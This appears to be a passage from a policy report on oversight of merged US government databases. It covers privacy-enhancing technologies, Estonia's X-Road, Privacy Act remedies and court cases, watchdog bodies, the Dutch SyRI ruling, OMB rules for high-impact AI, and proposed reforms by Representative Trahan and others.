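Governments have also tried secure computation on linked records. Estonian researchers used it in 2015 to study whether working during university kept students from graduating on time. They combined about 10 million tax records with half a million education records, and nobody doing the analysis could see an individual's data. In a pilot for the US Department of Education, reported in 2021, Georgetown University researchers used the method to produce student aid statistics from separately held records. Both projects produced statistics, so they are weaker evidence that the method could check millions of benefit claims every day.

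The protection fails if the people running all three computers combine their parts. If three federal agencies ran them, one presidential order might be enough to make them do this. Having a university or a state government run one of the computers would make it harder for an administration to combine the parts.

### Research enclaves and noisy totals

Many useful questions are about groups, such as whether a training program raised its participants' earnings. Researchers can answer these in a secure enclave, a controlled setting where they can study linked records but can't take them away. At a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, for example, researchers using confidential census data must get their project approved and swear to keep the data secret. They work on records without names, and staff check their results before releasing them.

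An enclave still holds linked records, so it needs protection against hackers and misuse. Approval and checking also take time. The delay may be acceptable for a study of a training program, but the Treasury can't use an enclave to decide whether to send a payment tonight.

In 2022 Congress authorized $9 million a year for five years to demonstrate a National Secure Data Service, which would help researchers link federal data. The demonstration has included the federal pilot in which a contractor linked records using encoded tokens instead of names.

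Published totals can also expose people, as the reconstruction of the 2010 census showed. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let *D* and *D′* be two databases that are identical except that one of them includes one more person's records. A method *M* of producing a statistic is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set *S* of possible results:

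Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives stronger protection.

Suppose a county wants to publish how many food aid recipients have had treatment for a drinking problem, and the true number is 412. Because one person can change this count by at most 1, the county can meet the guarantee by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution (a bell-like curve with a sharp peak) whose scale is 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the noise is between −6 and 6 about 95 percent of the time, so the county might publish 409.

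The factor *e*^0.5 is about 1.65. Someone who thought the nurse had a 2 percent chance of being in the count could raise that estimate to at most 3.3 percent after seeing the result, even if he already knew about everyone else.

Budgets add up when an agency publishes more statistics about the same people. Ten such counts would use a budget of 5, which allows a factor of about 148. For the 2020 census redistricting data, the Census Bureau set a total budget of 19.61 under a slightly looser version of the definition. The worst-case guarantee at that level is extremely weak, but the practical protection is probably much better because the bureau spread the budget over many tables. A smaller budget would have made the counts for small places less accurate.

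Differential privacy doesn't work for checking whether the nurse qualifies for a benefit, because it makes the published result depend very little on any one person's data, and an eligibility check has to depend on hers.

### Estonia's X-Road

Since 2001 Estonia has used a system called X-Road to connect government databases while each agency keeps its own records. If a benefits office wants to know whether a child lives at a parent's address, the exchange works roughly like this:

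1. The office sends the question through its own security server, which signs and encrypts it.
2. The population register's security server checks who sent the question and whether the register has given that office permission to ask it.
3. The register sends the answer straight back to the office.
4. Both servers keep signed and time-stamped logs.

The servers use a central directory to find one another, but the records don't pass through it. Estonians can also use the Data Tracker on a government website to see which agencies have looked at their records. If the retired nurse had such a tool, she could find out that an immigration officer had opened her Medicare file and ask why. But the tracker covers only databases whose owners have connected them to it, and agencies can hide some searches, such as those in criminal investigations.

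X-Road is also a form of consolidation. It differs from a master database mostly in its permissions, which a government that wanted more access could change. The logs would at least help an auditor see how officials had used the added access.

The Estonian system has also had failures. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 identity cards that could have let an attacker impersonate the owners. The government suspended the cards' digital functions until the owners updated their cards. In 2021 a hacker exploited a fault in a government service to download more than 286,000 people's identity photos. He already had their names and identification numbers, and he could request the photos one after another. Keeping the photos with their original agency did not protect them, because the service answered requests it should have refused.

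Estonia has fewer than 1.5 million people, and nearly all of them have a digital identity. The United States would need a reliable way for people to prove who they are before it could show them their access logs. Social Security numbers aren't enough, since thieves have stolen so many of them.

### A private search can still be unlawful

These methods limit what an agency learns from a search, but the agency still needs a lawful reason to search. ICE could have used private set intersection to compare its list of about 1.28 million people with tax records. It would then have learned only which of its addresses were current, without receiving any new ones. But the comparison would have used confidential tax information, so ICE would still have needed to satisfy section 6103.

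Encryption can also make misuse harder to notice. When ICE sent the IRS random numbers in place of ZIP codes, IRS staff could have seen the problem and refused the requests, but only because the requests were not encrypted. The agency that holds the records therefore has to know where the other list came from and approve the purpose of a comparison before it starts.

Suppose an official wants to know which people at a protest have seen a psychiatrist, so he privately compares a list of the protesters with Medicare's list of psychiatric patients. Medicare's staff never see the protesters' names, so they have no reason to object. The official learns nothing about the other patients, but he still finds out which protesters have seen a psychiatrist.

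## Who can check a merged system, and what reform would change

If an official secretly compares a list of protesters with Medicare's list of psychiatric patients, somebody outside his office has to find out before anyone can stop him. Several kinds of watchdog can investigate a federal agency, but most can only report what they find. Judges can order an agency to stop, but only after someone sues, and people rarely sue over a search they don't know about.

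### What a person can win in court

The Privacy Act lets people sue an agency in four situations. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan lists what a court can do in each:

| What the agency did | What a court can do |
|---|---|
| Refused to correct a person's record | Order the correction |
| Refused to show a person their record | Order the agency to produce it |
| Kept a bad record that led to a decision against the person | Award damages |
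| Broke another rule, such as the ban on disclosure, and harmed the person | Award damages |

The two kinds of suit for damages matter most for a merged database, and both are hard to win. The agency must have acted intentionally or willfully, so carelessness isn't enough. Some trial judges have also required the plaintiff to identify the official who disclosed the record, which is difficult if hundreds of people could have opened it.

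The Department of Labor put the Social Security number of a man claiming black lung benefits on legal notices it sent to other people. He said this distressed him, and he asked for the $1,000 minimum that the Privacy Act seems to guarantee. In *Doe v. Chao* (2004), the Supreme Court held that he first had to prove some actual damages.

*FAA v. Cooper* (2012) limited damages under the Privacy Act to financial loss. The case began after the government compared pilots' records with Social Security files and discovered that one pilot, Stanmore Cooper, had hidden his HIV infection from the aviation authorities. A trial judge found that the government had broken the Act, but Cooper received nothing because he claimed only emotional distress.

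Caution about damages makes practical sense because if everyone in a file of 300 million people could collect $1,000 for one unlawful disclosure, the government would owe $300 billion. Under the present rule, though, it owes nothing if nobody in the file can prove a financial loss, even if officials broke the law on purpose.

A plaintiff also needs standing. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly labeled 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government watch list. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue for damages because the company had sent their reports to businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose false labels had stayed in the company's files. By that reasoning, the retired nurse's case could depend on whether anyone opened her record, which usually only the agency can find out. Standing is easier to establish than it looked in 2025, since the full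 Fourth Circuit has accepted that giving DOGE access to Social Security records was probably enough of an injury.

### Getting a judge to stop a disclosure

The Privacy Act doesn't let a judge halt an unlawful disclosure while a case is pending. Liberal Currents' *Guardrails for Democracy* (2026) illustrates the problem with the case of Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. In August 2025 William Pulte, who heads the agency that regulates housing finance, publicly accused her of mortgage fraud in a post that included information from her mortgage files. She denied it. The Privacy Act would not have given her an order to stop further disclosures, but when Trump tried to fire her, she won a court order keeping her in office, because a president needs cause to remove a Fed governor. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, reports that the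 justices later ruled narrowly in her favor because the administration hadn't let her argue her case.

Most plaintiffs who want to stop a merger therefore rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. Judge Sooknanan used it against the expanded SAVE system. But it allows suits only over final agency actions for which no other law provides an adequate remedy. In 2025 a Fourth Circuit panel thought the Privacy Act's own list of remedies might rule out such suits. The Supreme Court had suggested the opposite in *Cooper* by mentioning the Administrative Procedure Act as a possible source of injunctions.

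The final action requirement also limits what plaintiffs can challenge. They can challenge an agency's decision to open a database to a new team, but a single official's improper search is harder to challenge this way because the agency never decided to allow it.

Even a successful suit can take a long time. Judge Cote's ruling of October 20, 2026, described in Trujillo's *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (2026), came 21 months after Trump created DOGE, and the judge left the remedy for later. The case covers the records of tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026).

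In 2025 the Supreme Court also barred judges from issuing injunctions that protect people nationwide when a narrower order would fully protect the plaintiffs. It left open whether a judge can still set aside a rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. Class actions could partly replace nationwide injunctions, but Liberal Currents notes that the Court has made them harder to bring.

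Courts still have the best record of any check since 2025. They stopped the IRS from sending addresses to ICE in bulk and blocked demands for food aid records. But the Supreme Court suspended the orders on Social Security records and SAVE, and the IRS sent thousands of addresses before a judge stepped in.

### Privacy officers and impact assessments

An agency's own privacy staff can act earlier than a court because they don't have to wait for someone to sue. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to write a privacy impact assessment before it builds or buys technology that handles identifiable information about the public. The assessment explains what information the agency will collect, why, who will receive it and how the agency will secure it. A senior official reviews the assessment, and the agency publishes it if practicable.

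The law doesn't let the privacy reviewer veto a system, so Homeland Security could keep running the expanded SAVE despite its own critical privacy reviews. Those reviews later helped the plaintiffs in court.

Outsiders have trouble enforcing the requirement too. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that the Electronic Privacy Information Center lacked standing to demand an assessment before the Census Bureau asked about citizenship. The court reasoned that Congress had required assessments to protect individuals' privacy, and that the group had not shown its members would suffer the kind of harm Congress meant to prevent.

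GAO found in 2022 that each of the 24 largest agencies had named a senior privacy official, but most of these officials had other primary duties, such as managing computer systems. Homeland Security has one of the stronger privacy offices on paper. Congress created it in 2002 and later let its chief subpoena private companies. But the department's handling of SAVE suggests that more staff and a clearer title won't be enough if an agency's leaders can ignore their privacy officials' advice.

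### White House rules for AI

The White House sets additional rules for AI that federal agencies use. The current rules come from OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which is strictest about "high-impact" AI. An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. Before and while using such a system, an agency must:

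- test it in realistic conditions
- write an assessment of its purpose, data quality and likely effects
- monitor it for problems
- train the staff who use it and keep a person accountable for its results
- give people a way to appeal, where appropriate
- seek feedback from users and the public

Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet these conditions. Several of the requirements are stronger than anything in the Privacy Act, especially the duty to test a system before using it on people.

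But each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. Homeland Security, for example, decided that ELITE, the tool that ranks addresses for immigration officers, wasn't high-impact. Nobody outside the executive branch enforces the memorandum, and a later president can withdraw it.

The rules also don't cover harmful systems that work without AI, such as Robodebt and SAVE. A rule that applied to any automated decision with serious consequences would cover both.

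### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Inspectors general can open an investigation in response to a tip or a request from Congress, or as part of their own audit plan. They can demand documents without anyone having to show an injury, so they could discover a secret search that no victim knows about. They can report their findings to the agency and Congress or refer a suspected crime to prosecutors, but they cannot order the agency to stop.

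In January 2025 Trump fired 17 or 18 inspectors general (counts vary) without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. According to Liberal Currents, a judge refused to reinstate those who sued, reasoning that Trump could send the notice and fire them again a month later. Congresswoman Trahan's office reports that in June 2025 Trump replaced the Department of Education's acting inspector general after she told Congress that officials had unreasonably denied and delayed her office's requests.

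Career auditors remain in the offices and continue their work after these dismissals. But an acting inspector general who could lose the job for reporting obstruction has a reason to avoid confrontation.

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 to review counterterrorism programs. Even with every seat filled, it would have little authority over a merger of benefit or tax records that had nothing to do with terrorism. Some seats are vacant, and Travis LeBlanc, a former member, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that the five-seat board needs at least three members to conduct business.

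Trump removed the board's three Democrats in January 2025, and LeBlanc and Edward Felten sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Judge Reggie Walton ruled their removal illegal that May. The D.C. Circuit (2025) then suspended his order. *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025), reports that the appeals court put the case on hold to wait for a Supreme Court ruling on the president's power to remove officials.

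By April 2026 only one member remained on the board, a Republican who had served in Trump's first administration. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes a report in which she supported the government's surveillance powers. A spokesperson replied that the board was issuing staff reports under rules the full board had adopted in 2024. The report may therefore be proper, but one member can't provide the disagreement Congress wanted from a bipartisan board. The lawsuit was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026) warned in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that it could affect other agencies too.

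### Congress, its auditors and the states

Congress can do far more than any inspector, because it can subpoena officials, refuse to fund a database or change the law. But the majority party controls the committees that use these powers, so Congress is least likely to act when the same party holds the White House. Trahan, a Democrat in a Republican-controlled House, could only write letters about DOGE's access to records at several agencies and ask inspectors general to investigate.

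GAO is better protected from the president than an inspector general. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. An exception in the Privacy Act also lets agencies give GAO records without the consent of the people the records are about. But Liberal Currents reports that OMB told GAO that agencies would cooperate only if an audit didn't unduly impede the president's priorities. It also reports that agencies have since ignored some of GAO's requests.

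The next comptroller general could affect how hard GAO pushes back. In November 2026 the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Nominations* (2026) listed the nominee as Eric Ueland, who has served as a deputy director of OMB. His experience could help him get answers from the agencies, but senators have good reason to ask whether he would enforce GAO's access against his former office.

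States can sometimes stop a merger before the federal government has a copy of the data. Liberal Currents reports that when some states refused to hand over food aid records, a judge found that the law governing food aid didn't authorize the Department of Agriculture's demand. The states therefore didn't have to rely on the Privacy Act's weak remedies.

This check works only for data that states hold. Ohio, for example, can't stop the IRS from sharing a tax return. Some states also want more federal data, as Ohio did when it joined the suit to expand SAVE.

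### What a Dutch court asked about SyRI

The Netherlands offers a useful comparison because a court there stopped a merged system without anyone having to prove a financial loss. System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a government program for finding benefit and tax fraud. It worked roughly like this:

1. A city and other agencies, such as the tax office, agreed to examine a group of people, often the residents of particular neighborhoods.
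2. A separate body joined the agencies' files and replaced names with codes. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, debts and education.
3. Software compared the joined records with a risk model. The separate body restored the names of the people it flagged and sent their records to the social affairs ministry.
4. Ministry analysts reviewed the flags and reported the people they considered most suspicious to the agencies, which could then investigate them.

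Privacy groups and a trade union sued over the SyRI legislation, and on February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague held that it violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life and allows a government to interfere with it only if the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But the government would not reveal the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people might change their behavior to avoid detection. The court therefore couldn't check how the model worked or whether it discriminated against people in the poor neighborhoods where the government had used it. The government also didn't have to tell people when SyRI processed their data. The court concluded that the law lacked enough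 safeguards to justify such a large intrusion.

If a disclosure fits one of the Privacy Act's exceptions, an American judge doesn't go on to ask whether the agency could have caught as much fraud with far less data. Secrecy also helps American agencies, because plaintiffs often have to prove what an agency did with their records. In the Dutch SyRI case, by contrast, the court held the government's refusal to explain its model against it.

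SyRI's merged files identified people by code instead of name until the software flagged them. This protected people from curious staff, but the court still wasn't convinced that the whole search was justified.

The Dutch approach has its own weaknesses. The ruling came more than five years after SyRI's legal basis took effect, and Dutch courts applied the childcare-benefit rules harshly for years before they began to protect parents. The government didn't appeal the SyRI ruling, but in 2024 parliament passed another law on data sharing, which critics call "Super SyRI". A proportionality test makes a government justify a merger, but if a court strikes down the law, the legislature can pass another with better safeguards or a better explanation.

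### European regulators who can give orders

European Union law also requires each member country to have an independent data protection authority. The authority can investigate complaints from anyone whose data an agency has processed, demand access to the data and order the agency to stop processing it. Each country decides whether its authority can fine public bodies.

Such a regulator can act much faster than a court. In April 2021, about a week after Portugal's census began, the data protection authority gave the national statistics institute 12 hours to stop sending census answers to the United States. The institute had been using Cloudflare, which DOGE staff also used. The Social Security Administration took ten months to tell a court about their use of it.

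The Dutch data protection authority was much slower. It fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 over the childcare-benefit data and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. By then, officials had been wrongly accusing parents for more than a decade. Fines do little to a government agency, since the money moves from one public account to another. The power to stop an agency is more useful, if the regulator learns about the problem in time.

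### Trahan's ten recommendations

In February 2026 Trahan released a 68-page plan that she said could be a blueprint for bipartisan reform, according to Government Executive (2026). Each of its ten recommendations addresses a different gap in the present law:

| Gap | What Trahan recommends |
|---|---|
| The Act leaves out most noncitizens and many files that nobody looks up by name | Cover everyone and all identifiable information |
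| A staff directory and a national citizenship check follow the same rules | Scale the rules to the risk of each purpose |
| A president can create a new purpose by signing an order | Let only Congress authorize purposes, and allow only necessary and proportionate use |
| Agencies buy personal data with little scrutiny | Vet purchased datasets before agencies use them |
| Agencies stretch the need-to-know and routine use exceptions | Replace both with a list of permitted purposes |
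| Notices, matching agreements and assessments are scattered | Publish them in one searchable inventory |
| Agencies expose more data than a task requires | Use privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Many violations carry no remedy | Allow injunctions, deletion orders and damages for distress, and raise penalties |
| The president can remove the watchdogs | Put a privacy watchdog in Congress |
| Privacy officials have other jobs | Give each agency a chief privacy officer who reports to its head |

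The gap in coverage dates back to at least 1977, when a commission Congress created to study the Act described how the Veterans Administration compiled lists of names for another agency by searching for psychiatric diagnoses, ages and other traits instead of names.

The Privacy Act Modernization Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey and their colleagues, would close much of this gap. It would treat any information that an agency could reasonably link to a person or their device as a record. A fraud score next to the nurse's name would clearly be a record, but a conclusion that an AI system could draw about her and hasn't yet drawn might still not be. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, also calls for expanded coverage and independent oversight.

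Wider coverage would by itself create more paperwork, so the Office of Congresswoman Trahan would also make the rules stricter or looser depending on risk. Its plan follows the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who argues that how data are used matters more than how sensitive they look. A home address is harmless when Social Security uses it to mail a letter, but much less so when it appears on a map for deportation officers. The plan would make some sharing easier than it is now, because agencies could share data for low-risk purposes without asking for consent.

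Trahan wants Congress, rather than OMB, to assign the risk levels. This would stop an agency from declaring its own project harmless, but Congress would have to rate the purposes behind thousands of federal programs and keep the ratings current. A majority that favored more deportations could also rate immigration enforcement as low-risk.

### Remedies and penalties

The Wyden-Markey bill would let people recover damages for harm other than financial loss, which would reverse *Cooper*. It would also add punitive damages for willful violations. Trahan's plan would let judges halt unlawful processing and order agencies to delete the data and any AI models they had trained on it. The power to order models deleted would be an important change because the matching rules may not cover them.

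Liberal Currents would go further and make officials personally liable for intentional or reckless violations. This could deter an official who expects a pardon, because a president can pardon a federal crime but can't cancel damages that a court has awarded to a private person. It could also make a cautious clerk refuse a lawful request, since even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. Limiting liability to senior officials who approve a disclosure would reduce this problem.

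These remedies depend on better oversight. None of them helps someone who never learns about a violation, and if a court orders an agency to delete its copies, somebody has to check that it has found them all.

### An office with access to the logs

Trahan's proposed watchdog could be a new office in Congress or part of GAO. Agencies would automatically send it logs of their high-risk data processing, and its staff could inspect the systems through read-only accounts. In the protesters' case, the office might notice that an official with no Medicare duties had compared an outside list with psychiatric records. It could then ask for the list without waiting for a protester to complain.

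The logs would need strong protection, because an entry showing that someone looked up the nurse's psychiatric bills reveals that she has some. A watchdog that kept every agency's logs would attract the same hackers as a merged database. It would be safer to leave names out of the central logs and let investigators request them when a search looks improper.

Trahan would also abolish the Data Integrity Boards, which she calls ineffectual, and give their work to the new watchdog and the chief privacy officers. Congress could first publish the boards' records of rejected and revised agreements, then decide whether the boards are useful.

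### Limits on buying data

An agency that can't get information from another agency may be able to buy it. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan cites reports that the government bought data on 98 million users of a prayer app. Agencies also buy data for more ordinary reasons. In 2021 the Department of Labor awarded the data company LexisNexis a contract worth up to $1.2 billion, later reduced to $528 million, to prevent unemployment insurance fraud.

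Trahan would require agencies to use an approval process like the one for cloud computing services, in which one security review can serve many agencies. Reviewers would check a dataset's quality and privacy risks and publish the approval. This would expose bad data and secret purchases, but an agency could still buy a dataset that passed.

A separate bill would restrict purchases more directly. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Wyden, 2026) deals mainly with intelligence surveillance, but congress.wiki (2026) summarizes provisions that would restrict law enforcement's purchase and use of sensitive commercial data. The bill would also limit prosecutors' use of unlawfully obtained commercial data as evidence. Investigators could face delays and lose access to some information, according to the summary, which lists no progress on the bill since its introduction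 in March 2026.

Trahan's office argues that the Privacy Act pushes agencies toward data brokers. A benefit office with a deadline may find it quicker to buy an applicant's income history than to get it from another agency. If Congress restricted purchases without making low-risk sharing easier, the benefit office might have to pay claims with fewer checks. A yes-or-no answer from the IRS would be more accurate than a broker's file and reveal less about the applicant.

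### Cost and delay

Stronger oversight would cost money. Trahan's plan states that "an unfunded mandate is an unimplementable mandate", but it doesn't formally recommend an amount. Combining overlapping notices and reviewing purchased datasets only once would save some work. Without estimates of the costs and savings, nobody can tell whether the plan would pay for itself.

Delay also costs money, because wrong payments continue during a review. A six-month review of the Treasury's access to the full death file would have cost up to $57 million, based on the Treasury's estimate for 2024. Congress could avoid most of this loss by exempting simple, low-risk checks from advance review while still requiring agencies to verify each match before stopping a payment.

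For a riskier program, delay can be worth the cost. The two Robodebt settlements totaled very roughly US$400 million, so a review that prevented one such scheme could justify about seven delays of $57 million each, even without counting the harm to the people involved. This holds only if reviewers would catch the bad program, which Australia's Ombudsman failed to do.

### Who may control the watchdog

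The hardest objection to overcome is constitutional. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress may not limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, because the commission exercises executive power (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). Supporters of this view argue that voters can hold a president responsible for the government only if the president controls the people who run it. A privacy regulator that could shut down an elected president's program would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

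After *Slaughter*, a president could probably fire the head of an American version of a European data protection authority. Moving the office into Congress would protect its staff from dismissal by the president but limit their powers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Trahan's plan would therefore give its watchdog only the power to investigate and issue nonbinding opinions. Liberal Currents argues that Congress could still protect inspectors general with fixed terms because they give advice and don't make policy, but *Slaughter* makes it harder to predict whether courts would allow this.

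Federal courts are therefore the only American bodies that are both independent of the president and able to give an agency binding orders. A watchdog in Congress could make the courts more effective by finding unlawful searches, telling the people affected, and publishing evidence they could use in a lawsuit. For this to work, Congress would also have to let judges issue injunctions under the Privacy Act. A president might still refuse to send the logs, citing executive privilege, and the resulting lawsuit could take years. Congress could shorten the dispute by cutting off money for any high-risk system whose logs it didn't receive.

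### Which check would catch which failure

Some failures need a check before the data move, while others become visible only when someone reviews what an agency did:

| Failure | Check most likely to catch it | Main weakness today |
|---|---|---|
| New staff get access to records they don't need | A court order, supported by outside review of access logs | Rulings can come after the staff have left |
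| An agency requests tax addresses in bulk without meeting the legal conditions | Staff at the agency that holds the data | Political leaders can overrule or replace them |
| An official searches for people by illness or nationality | Wider Privacy Act coverage and an independent auditor | The Act may not apply, and victims don't know |
| An old citizenship code makes a citizen look ineligible | Verification and notice before anyone acts | The matching rules don't cover every use |
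| Software treats average income as proof of a debt | A legal review before launch and a real right of appeal | Officials can hide or ignore legal advice |
| A secret model ranks people by risk | A proportionality test and rules for high-impact AI | US law has no general test, and agencies classify their own tools |
| Copies survive after a court orders their deletion | Complete logs and an inspection by someone outside the agency | Agencies have lost track of copies |
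| An agency buys data that it couldn't lawfully demand | A limit on purchases | Congress has not passed the proposed limits |
| A later Congress permits a harmful new use of old records | Deletion of records that no program still needs | Pensions and taxes require some records for decades |
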